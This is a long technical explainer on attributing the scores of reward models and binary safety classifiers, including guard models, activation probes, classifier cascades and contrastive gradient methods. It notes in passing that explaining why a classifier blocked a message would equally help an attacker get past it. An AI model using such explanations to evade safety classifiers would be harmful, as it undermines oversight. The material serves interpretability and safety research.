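# Explaining the scores of reward models and binary safety classifiers

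## Models that output a single score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. A safety classifier also outputs one number, which estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and the surrounding software intervenes when that number passes a threshold. Developers usually build both from large language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Reward models help train these chatbots, while safety classifiers check users' messages and the chatbots' replies after deployment.

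A harm score of 0.98 may depend on what a message asks for or on one alarming word in it, and the score alone doesn't show which. Interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, offers many methods for telling such cases apart. But most of the standard methods were developed for models that choose one output from many, such as the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A model with a single output makes no such choice, so defining what to explain takes some care.

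### From next-word prediction to a reward

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so one token's probability can rise only if the combined probability of the others falls.

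A reward model has no use for a vocabulary. Its developers remove the unembedding and attach a scalar head, which consists of one weight vector w_r and one constant b. If h is the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token of the response, the reward is

r = w_r · h + b

The dot product multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w_r and sums the results. Geometrically, w_r is a direction in the space where h lives, the reward direction, and r rises as h moves along it. Nothing bounds r above or below. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, gives a typical recipe: the head starts from random weights, and training then adjusts the whole network along with it. The underlying model can be large. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, has 72 billion parameters below its single linear output. (Some reward models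 output several named scores, for correctness or verbosity say, and combine them afterwards.)

The score is read at the last token because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can draw on the whole text. The head can also be applied at earlier positions, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the standard recipe discards those outputs in both training and use. Training therefore never directly constrains the earlier scores, which matters to anyone who hopes to find the sentence where a response went wrong by tracking how the score changes.

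### Training on comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. The training data therefore consists of preference pairs, two responses to the same prompt with a label for the preferred one. To get from pairs to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the rule in a few steps. Suppose each response has a positive strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A). The result is

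P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where the sigmoid is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the reward difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.82.

The training loss for one pair is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.20 if the person chose A and about 1.70 if the person chose B. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs. It raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression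 on reward differences.

The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, and the constant b cancels out of every comparison, so the scale has no natural zero. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a particular obstacle to explaining reward models, because traditional explanation methods usually need an output whose value is meaningful on its own.

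Once trained, the reward model stands in for the human judges. A chatbot in training generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which introduces a software library for studying reward models, argues that a chatbot trained this way inherits whatever wrong preferences its reward model encodes, often in amplified form.

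### Three forms of safety classifier

Like a reward model, the simplest safety classifier is a language model with a scalar head, but it adds a sigmoid that turns the output into a probability. The number before the sigmoid is the log-odds of "harmful". Developers train the classifier on texts labeled safe or unsafe instead of on comparisons, so its scale, unlike a reward model's, has a meaningful zero, at even odds. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) attaches a head of this kind to a small open language model and applies it to every token of a chatbot's reply as the reply appears. The guard flags the reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold is meant to catch harmful answers only a few tokens long, and the lower one is meant to catch replies that drift into harm. The application around the guard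 then decides whether to cut the reply off, replace the rest with something safe, or let it finish and send it to review.

Other guards keep the unembedding and output their verdict as a word. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model at Meta to do this. The model's input contains a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and instructions on the format of the answer. Its output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" comes a line with the categories that the text violates. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" still provides a single score. If z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the two words, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, this probability is sigmoid(z_unsafe − z_safe).

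Reading that number correctly takes more care than reading a scalar head. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard that answers "Yes" or "No", and sums the probabilities of each word's different spellings among the most likely tokens. The verdict's position also differs between guards. In WildGuard, an open guard model, it comes after the words "Harmful request:", and *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) warns that the label has almost no probability at the first token. An explanation of a score read there would describe a number that plays no part in the guard's decision.

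The cheapest design is a probe, a small classifier that takes its input from the internal activations of another model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The plain linear version takes the residual stream vector x_j at each of the n tokens of a prompt, from one layer near the middle of the chatbot, and computes

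score = sigmoid( (1/n) Σ w · x_j + b )

with w and b learned from labelled prompts. The chatbot has to compute the x_j anyway, so the extra cost is tiny. The best probes in the study, which combine the tokens in more elaborate ways, performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The findings fed into probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

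McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations by mistake, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither was good enough to justify acting on users directly, but that a probe could serve as a first filter and pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model. Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade with two thresholds. Text that scores below the lower threshold passes, text that scores above the upper one is classed as an attack, and a language model decides the cases in between. Paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

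### Why people want a score explained

One reason to explain a score is to audit what training rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. To find out why, the company compared answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. One reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, tended to score the answers with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The post does not specify what kind of model produced the signal, though the question of what it rewards would be the same for any kind. The comparison also does not show whether the word itself or the playful style around it earned the extra reward. Separating the two would require replacing only the word and scoring the answer again.

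Blocked messages are a more everyday case. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that hand requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company acknowledged that some of the requests they catch are harmless. Users who turn the automatic switch off can, according to Anthropic's help pages, edit a blocked message and try again. Without knowing what set the classifier off, they are guessing. (An explanation would of course help an attacker in the same way.)

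A model can also perform well for the wrong reason by learning a shortcut. Lenin and colleagues found one in the first version of their guard. In 97.8% of the unsafe responses in its training data, the harm began at the first token, so the guard could do well by scoring the prompt and ignoring the answer. They tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and the guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 responses aimed at its failures and averaged the old and new weights. False alarms on six benchmarks fell by 38%. They also describe false alarms set off by single words, such as "coke" for the drink or "shoot" for photography.

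### Attribution, probing and circuits

Attribution methods divide a score among the words of the input or the parts of the network. For a reward model, the division among parts follows partly from algebra. The final vector h is the sum of everything the layers added to the residual stream, and the head is linear, so the score r is also a sum, with one term for each attention part and each MLP. (This treats the rescaling that most models apply just before the head as fixed.) Nadaf stresses that a part's term in the sum differs from the effect of removing that part, because the outputs of later layers depend on what earlier layers add.

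Probing uses classifiers like those described on the previous pages to test what information a reward model's activations carry. A researcher trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a response, such as its length or politeness, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the reward may not depend on it.

Circuit researchers look for a small set of model parts that together carry out a given computation. Their main tool is activation patching, in which they run the model on one input, replace a single internal activation with its value from another input, and measure how much the output changes. Patching is slower than the other approaches, but it intervenes on the model, which is necessary to support a causal claim.

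### Faithful and plausible explanations

All these methods produce pictures and lists that people find convincing, which is itself a problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. Suppose the first version of HaloGuard blocks a reply that contains dangerous instructions. A heat map with the instructions in red would satisfy nearly any reviewer, but it would be wrong if the score came from the prompt. A reviewer could detect this by replacing the instructions with a polite refusal, because the score would hardly change.

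Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlights look better when the output is correct, but the highlights would not reflect how the model produced that output.

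The same caution applies to *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 18 guard models could quote the evidence for their verdicts. The model that quoted best scored 84% to 88% on its verdicts, on a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms, but its quotations scored only 12% to 15% on overlap with the reference evidence. That is a poor result for anyone who wants a guard to show a reviewer the offending passage. But the test measures agreement with reference evidence that came mostly from three other language models, and a guard could quote the expected passage even if it reached its verdict some other way.

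A test of faithfulness must be one that the explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on systems that describe a model's activations in sentences, argues for this requirement and cites earlier work on methods that gave the same explanation after researchers had randomised the model's weights. It gives the example of a description saying that a model is deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but may be false. Researchers can test the description by using it to predict what the model would do if that internal state were different, then changing the state and checking the result. A simpler test for heat maps is to erase the words marked as important and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information.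 They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and type of input, rather than classify it as faithful or unfaithful.

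## What class contrast does, and what is left of it with one output

Researchers developed many attribution methods on image classifiers, which output one logit per class for up to a thousand classes. These methods usually work backwards through the network from the logit of the highest-scoring class to find the pixels that raised it. Class-contrastive attribution instead works backwards from the difference between that logit and the logits of competing classes.

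*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows the difference on a photograph of a seabird. The classifier assigned a probability of 0.731 to northern fulmar and 0.221 to black-footed albatross. Grad-CAM, which draws coarse heat maps from a late layer of the network, highlighted the bird for both classes because both logits depend on it. Wang and Wang then blurred the regions that the albatross map marked as evidence against an albatross. This should have raised the albatross probability, but the probability fell below 0.05. When they did the same with a contrastive map, the albatross probability rose to 0.835.

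A scalar head has no competing classes, so it isn't obvious what class contrast could offer for a reward model or a safety classifier. The answer is different for the two, as a short derivation shows.

### Why one class's logit can mislead

Take a toy classifier that sorts messages into three classes, and suppose that each logit is a plain sum of one contribution per word. For the message "shoot the scene", where "the" contributes nothing, the contributions are:

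| Class | "shoot" | "scene" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Allowed | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-harm | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the classifier wrongly labels the message violent. An explanation of the "violent" logit assigns each of the two words a credit of 1. But deleting "scene" would raise the probability of "violent" from 0.665 to 0.787, because the word adds more to the "allowed" logit than to the "violent" logit.

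Adding 5 to the contribution of "scene" in every row changes the logits to 7, 6 and 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The explanation of the "violent" logit now gives "scene" six times the credit of "shoot". Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) state in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any single function of the input to all the logits leaves every prediction unchanged and can change the explanation of a single logit arbitrarily.

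Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to a real image classifier, VGG19. They added ten times the summed activations at the top left position of a late layer to every logit. The classifier's probabilities did not change, but Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits moved to the top left corner of the picture, whether it showed a football or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed on the object. Further training would not repair the altered network, because the addition has no effect on the training loss. For the same reason, Lerma and Lucas think a milder version of the problem could arise by accident.

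In ordinary networks, logit maps usually look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation. A logit can also be read as a measure, up to a constant, of how typical a picture is of its class. They found that training a classifier to make this reading more accurate improved its logit maps, while training it to make the reading less accurate degraded them. If they are right, a logit map mostly shows what makes a picture look like a typical albatross rather than what distinguishes it from a fulmar.

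### Deriving the contrast

Write y_k for the logit of class k and t for the class to explain. The softmax probability of t is

p_t = e^(y_t) / Σ_k e^(y_k)

Raising y_t raises p_t at the rate p_t(1 − p_t), and raising the logit y_s of a rival class lowers p_t at the rate p_t p_s. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive both rates. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each entry of the input changes. By the chain rule,

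∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) ∇y_t − Σ_{s≠t} p_t p_s ∇y_s

The rivals divide the remaining probability, 1 − p_t, among themselves. Call the share of rival s α_s, so that p_s = (1 − p_t) α_s. This share is the softmax computed over the rivals alone, e^(y_s) / Σ_{k≠t} e^(y_k). Substituting it and taking out the common factor gives

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) [ ∇y_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇y_s ]

Wang and Wang call the bracket the weighted contrast. It is the gradient of the target logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the other classes' logits, with more weight on the more probable classes. Because the weights add up to one, anything added to all the logits contributes equally to both terms and cancels.

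In the toy example, "allowed" has a share of 0.731 and "self-harm" a share of 0.269. The bracket for "shoot" is 1 − (0.731 × −1 + 0.269 × −1) = 2. For "scene" it is 1 − (0.731 × 2 + 0.269 × 1) = −0.73. The contrast therefore has the right sign for both words, and adding 5 to the value for "scene" in every row does not change it. The factor in front of the bracket, 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.223, is the same for both words.

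The log-odds of class t, log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), equal y_t − log Σ_{s≠t} e^(y_s). Differentiating this expression gives exactly the bracket, so weighted contrast is the gradient of the log-odds.

Earlier methods weighted the other classes differently. Mean contrast subtracts their plain average, and max contrast subtracts only the strongest one. On a classifier of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that mean contrast gave almost the same maps as no contrast, because the many irrelevant species cancelled one another out. Max contrast gave exactly opposite maps for the two leading species and did not take the third into account.

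Starting the backward pass at p_t instead of y_t gives the weighted contrast directly, up to the common factor, without computing a separate map for every class. Wang and Wang show that this also works for methods that multiply the gradient by the input or by internal activations. These include Grad-CAM if its last step, which discards negative values, is removed.

### What the reproduction confirmed

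Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. In the first, they tested nine image classifiers by nudging every pixel of a picture slightly in the direction a map indicated. Nudging by the weighted contrast or the max contrast raised the probability of the target class and the classifier's accuracy. Nudging by the plain logit gradient or the mean contrast raised the target logit instead. These results agree with the original paper. They are also close to what the algebra guarantees, since small steps along the gradient of a quantity should raise that quantity, and Eriksson and colleagues call them very expected.

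The second experiment kept only the regions that a map marked as positive, or only those it marked as negative, and blurred the rest. It used pictures of birds for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues computed the probability of each of the two leading species relative to the other. The runner-up's relative probability averaged 0.288 before any blurring. Keeping the positive regions of its ordinary Grad-CAM map raised this to 0.461, and keeping those of its contrastive map raised it to 0.759. Keeping only the negative regions should have lowered it, but it rose to 0.402 with the ordinary map and fell to 0.199 with the contrastive one. Wang and Wang's own figures for the ordinary and contrastive maps were similar, at 0.406 and 0.776 with the positive regions and 0.418 and 0.137 with the negative ones.

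When the classifier was confident, most of this advantage disappeared. On pictures whose runner-up had a probability below 0.1, the winning species had an initial probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions left it at 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive map. The negative regions still showed a gap, 0.442 against 0.351. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the subtracted gradients largely cancel when no other class stands out. Contrast therefore helps most when similar classes have close probabilities.

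The replication team could not reproduce the look of the published heat maps. Their maps had much larger negative areas, and for every picture they selected, ordinary Grad-CAM marked more area as negative than as positive, which contradicts a claim in the original paper. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe its procedure in enough detail to check. On vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to that of language models, most Grad-CAM maps were nonsense with or without contrast, and a method that traces attention through the layers worked better.

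They also found errors in the equations for the nudging experiment. After each step, a pixel should stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. The published limits don't enforce this because "min" and "max" are swapped. The formula also takes the gradient at the original picture in every step instead of at the current one. The paper reports ε as 0.001, but the original researchers told Eriksson and colleagues that they had used 0.003. These errors don't affect the derivation, and the corrected experiment supports the same conclusion.

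### Two classes

With two classes there is only one rival, so its share is 1 and the bracket becomes ∇y_1 − ∇y_2. Mean, max and weighted contrast are then the same. The probability of the first class is sigmoid(y_1 − y_2), by the same algebra that relates a preference to a reward difference. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) therefore runs Grad-CAM on y_1 − y_2 instead of y_1. Without the toy classifier's "self-harm" row, the "violent" score minus the "allowed" score is 1, to which "shoot" contributes 2 and "scene" contributes −1.

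With more than two classes, DiffGradCAM subtracts a summary of all the rivals. To test whether this protects against tampering, Piland and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers so that their Grad-CAM maps would highlight the edges of the picture. On ResNet-50, the tampering changed ordinary Grad-CAM maps by an average of 0.232 (in mean squared difference) and maps with mean contrast by only 0.057. On the newer ConvNeXt, mean contrast did not help, as its maps changed by 0.115 and ordinary ones by 0.111. On untampered networks, the two kinds of map were nearly identical, which fits Wang and Wang's observation about birds. Mean contrast can thus remove a disturbance common to all logits without showing much about how two similar classes differ. All of these experiments used at least seven classes, so only the algebra supports the two-class case.

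### A single logit with a sigmoid

A safety classifier with a scalar head outputs one logit z and computes p = sigmoid(z). This is the same as a two-class softmax in which the "safe" logit is always zero, because sigmoid(z) = e^z / (e^z + e^0), so z already contains the contrast between the two classes. Wang and Wang prove a version of this for linear classifiers. When one-output and two-output classifiers are trained by gradient descent on the same data, the single weight vector is equivalent to the difference between the two class vectors. They also say that explaining a plain output is adequate for binary classification with a single output and for regression, where a model predicts a quantity.

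Starting the backward pass at the probability then gives

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z

With one output, the bracket that could change the relative importance of the words is gone, and a single factor multiplies the whole map. If the toy message has z = 1, with 2 from "shoot" and −1 from "scene", then p = 0.731 and the factor is 0.197. The values in the probability map are then 0.39 for "shoot" and −0.20 for "scene". "Shoot" still weighs twice as much as "scene", and most software rescales a heat map before drawing it, so the heat maps for z and p would look the same.

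The factor is at most 0.25, when p = 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain. It is about 0.02 at p = 0.98 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Suppose a constant of 5.9 raises the toy logit to 6.9. The probability is now 0.999 and the map's entries shrink to 0.002 and −0.001, although the words contribute as much to the logit as before. Researchers call this saturation. It makes wrongly blocked messages harder to investigate, because the most confident false alarms produce the maps with the smallest values, and small entries may round to zero in low-precision arithmetic.

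For a softmax classifier, choosing where to start is a real trade-off. Logits avoid saturation but are open to the shared shift, while probabilities have the opposite strengths. Lerma and Lucas advise using probabilities in general and logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients. Tests on image classifiers in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise favoured different choices for different families of methods. With one sigmoid output the trade-off disappears. Nobody can add a function to the only logit without changing the predictions, so explaining the logit avoids both problems. (Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path of inputs, meets a different factor at each point of the path, so its two maps can differ in more than scale.)

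The factor also matters when combining maps from several outputs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a related problem in tracing a language model's answers back to its training documents. Their scores used the gradient of the standard training loss, −log p, which is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds. Tokens that the model predicted confidently therefore added almost nothing to the scores, even when they stated the fact in question. In one test, the standard method found 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and also averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

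Their task is different, but the same arithmetic applies to a guard that scores every token of a reply, such as HaloGuard 2.0. Summing the maps of the token probabilities would give a token with p = 0.7 about 210 times the weight of one with p = 0.999. The second token would hardly appear in the total, though it is the one that triggers the guard. Summing the maps of the logits avoids this.

With a single output, we do lose the ability to split a concept's effect on the margin between two classes into its effects on each class's logit. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) makes this split for an image classifier, using visual concepts extracted from its activations. For beagles against English foxhounds, several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled. This suggests that those concepts represent something like "hound". For beagles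 against Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the classifier confuses less often, more concepts favoured the beagle. With a scalar head, we can see that "scene" lowers the harm score by 1, but not whether that change combines an increase from evidence of violence with a larger decrease from evidence of film-making.

### Guards that answer with a word

Guards such as Llama Guard answer "safe" or "unsafe", so they have two competing outputs to contrast. The right quantity to explain is the difference between the two logits, z_unsafe − z_safe. If the "violent" and "allowed" rows of the toy table stand for "unsafe" and "safe", explaining the "unsafe" logit alone again gives "shoot" and "scene" equal credit, while explaining the difference gives them 2 and −1.

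A plausible source of the shared shift is the instruction in a guard's input to answer "safe" or "unsafe", which presumably raises both logits. An explanation of z_unsafe alone could then highlight the instruction as a reason for the verdict. Subtracting one logit from the other removes whatever the instruction adds equally to both. The rest of the vocabulary matters little as long as "safe" has nearly all of the probability not assigned to "unsafe".

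The logit difference is easy to compute because the unembedding is linear. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it as the final residual stream vector multiplied by the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. This vector difference plays the same role for a guard as a scalar head's weight vector does for a reward model. The paper studies why small language models fail on standard benchmarks by tracing the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct one back to the input.

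Much of their difficulty was in finding a suitable pair of tokens. They required that replacing the wrong token with the alternative put the model back on a correct path, and only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a pair that passed all their checks. They conclude that the method is informative for some failures but does not apply to all of them. Users of a guard don't have to search for a pair, because the answer format fixes both words.

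### A single reward

The softmax of a single reward r is e^r / e^r = 1 for every prompt and response. The gradient of a constant is zero, so a map that starts from this "probability" is zero everywhere. In the formula for the weighted contrast, the factor p_t(1 − p_t) is zero, and there are no other classes to weight by the shares α_s. If the toy words contribute 2 and −1 to a reward of 1, the method returns 0 for both. Code written for classifiers can produce this blank map without an error message, and a user might take it to mean that no word mattered.

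Applying a sigmoid to the reward produces a map scaled by p(1 − p), but this factor is arbitrary because rewards have no natural zero. Adding 100 to all rewards would shrink every map to nearly zero without changing any preference.

In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) tried to explain single scores by contrast. Their network rates the quality of a distorted photograph between 0 and 1, and they asked, for instance, why it gave a picture of a lighthouse 0.58 rather than 0.75. They computed the gradient of the squared distance between the actual score and the alternative, and passed it to Grad-CAM. With 0.75 as the alternative, the resulting map highlighted distortions in the lighthouse. With 1, it also highlighted the cliff and parts of the sky.

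The same method would do less on a reward model, which gives one number to the whole response. The gradient of (r − q)² is 2(r − q)∇r, so choosing another value q only rescales the map, and reverses its sign when q passes r. The photograph maps could differ in shape, probably because the network scores a picture patch by patch, which lets the factor vary from place to place.

With one output, the plain gradient of the reward remains, as does any other attribution of r itself. In the toy example, the gradient gives 2 and −1 and needs no rescaling. A reward model is not quite a regression model, because its training fixes only differences between rewards, so Wang and Wang's exemption for regression may not fully apply. Adding any function of the prompt to the rewards of all its responses would leave every preference unchanged, but it would change the attribution of one reward to the words of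 the prompt. This is the shared shift again, with responses in place of classes, and it cancels when the explanation contrasts two responses to the same prompt.

### Which methods need rival outputs

| Quantity explained | Needs rival outputs? | Result with a scalar head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit or reward | No | Usable directly; 2 and −1 in the toy example |
| Margin over the mean or the strongest rival, as in DiffGradCAM | Yes | Undefined, as there is nothing to subtract |
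| Softmax probability, equivalent to Wang and Wang's weighted contrast | Yes | Probability always 1, map zero everywhere |
| Sigmoid probability | No | Logit map times p(1 − p); faint when the classifier is certain |
| Log-odds of a sigmoid output | No | Identical to the logit map |
| Difference between two words' logits, as in Tan and colleagues | Yes, one | Unavailable; suits guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe" |
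| Separate effects on target and rival, as in Visser and colleagues | Yes, one | Only the net effect remains |
| Squared distance from a chosen score q, as in Prabhushankar and colleagues | No | Map of the score times 2(r − q) |

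## Choosing what a score is compared with

A method that explains a reward of 2.0 by giving each word of the response a share is dividing the difference between 2.0 and another number. That number is often the score of a blank input, and users may never look at it. In a classifier with many classes, the score of one class can be compared with the scores of the others, but a model with one output needs a reference value, such as a threshold, or the score of another text.

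Reward models need more care here than most models with a single output, because training on preference pairs leaves part of every reward undetermined.

### What preference pairs leave open

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Pick any function c of the prompt alone, and define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

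The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on such differences, so the two models have the same loss on every pair, predict the same preference probabilities and rank the responses to any prompt in the same order. No amount of comparison data can distinguish them, even if c is arbitrary, such as 100 for prompts that mention cats and 0 for the rest.

The two models also train the same chatbot, at least in theory. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drifting from the starting model. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to the score multiplies this expression by e^(c(x)/β) for every response to the prompt, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are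 scaled to add up to one.

Real reward models differ in c. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combining several reward models, points out that taking the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own c. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss can't explain all of this, since three of the six models learned from ratings of single responses. Training on ratings does constrain c, because the loss grows when a prompt's rewards are on average too high or too low.

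### Prompt words and response words

The free choice of c matters for attribution because c can depend on any word of the prompt. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to a short and a long answer, with and without the word "briefly" in the prompt:

| Answer | Prompt with "briefly" | Prompt without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Long | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Deleting "briefly" lowers the short answer's reward by 0.5, so an explanation of that reward would give the word a credit of +0.5. If we subtract 3 from every reward whose prompt contains "briefly", the left column becomes −1.5 and −3.5. The credit for "briefly" in the short answer's reward then changes from +0.5 to −2.5, even though no preference has changed.

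Subtracting c doesn't change the attribution to the response. Under the prompt with "briefly", making the short answer long lowers the score by 2 points both before and after the subtraction. More generally, c doesn't depend on the response, so its gradient with respect to the response is zero. Any method that explains a sum by adding the explanations of its terms, and gives no credit to inputs that a term doesn't depend on, will assign all of c to the prompt.

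This protection has a gap, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the proof also works if c depends on something that all the responses to a prompt share. If every training answer about tides mentions the Moon, the training pairs never compare an answer that mentions it with one that doesn't. Training then doesn't determine the credit for "Moon" in an answer, just as it doesn't determine the credit for "tides" in the prompt. This may be common. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, the scores still clustered substantially by original prompt, which means that the responses themselves carry much of the offset. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, gives a general rule that fits this case: comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

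### What the reward difference fixes

The reward difference between two responses doesn't depend on c, as proved above. In the table, the short answer scores 2 more than the long one with "briefly" in the prompt and 0 more without it, so "briefly" gets a credit of 2 in the difference. Subtracting 3 from the left column changes neither difference. A prompt word's contribution to a preference can therefore be well defined even though its contribution to a single reward is arbitrary.

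A difference between two rewards is the log-odds of a preference, so it also has a natural zero and a unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that the unit is fixed because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a set amount of noise in human judgement. Doubling all rewards would therefore change the predicted probabilities, while adding a constant to all of them would not. The unit is no longer fixed if the model also learns how noisy each judgement is, and the paper restores it by using judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds.

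Sometimes, though, c is part of what needs explaining. Developers use reward models to filter training data, and a filter that keeps the highest-scoring 30% of responses to many prompts compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made c cancel in such a filter by subtracting from each score the average reward of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. This changed between 23% and 50% of the kept responses. For all six reward models, human raters found the kept responses less helpful than before, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The offset evidently helped identify prompts with good responses, at least on this dataset, where human ratings also varied between prompts. If the filter kept a response because of its prompt's offset, an explanation of the reward difference would leave out that reason.

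### Reference values in regression

Researchers who explain regression models, such as those that predict prices, have worked on the choice of reference for longer. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should state a reference value ỹ as part of the question. The function to explain is then

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

where f is the model and x now stands for its whole input. They illustrate it with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100 and another 900, and the price is the higher bid. Measured from 0, both bidders share the credit for the price, since either alone would have raised it well above nothing. But suppose the seller won't accept less than 1,000. The question becomes why the price is 100 above that, and only the higher bidder deserves credit.

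Shapley values credit each input with its average effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs one by one. If a missing bid counts as 0, the higher bid raises the price by 1,100 when added first and by 200 when added second, for an average of 650. The lower bid raises it by 900 when added first and by nothing when added second, for an average of 450. The two credits add up to the price of 1,100.

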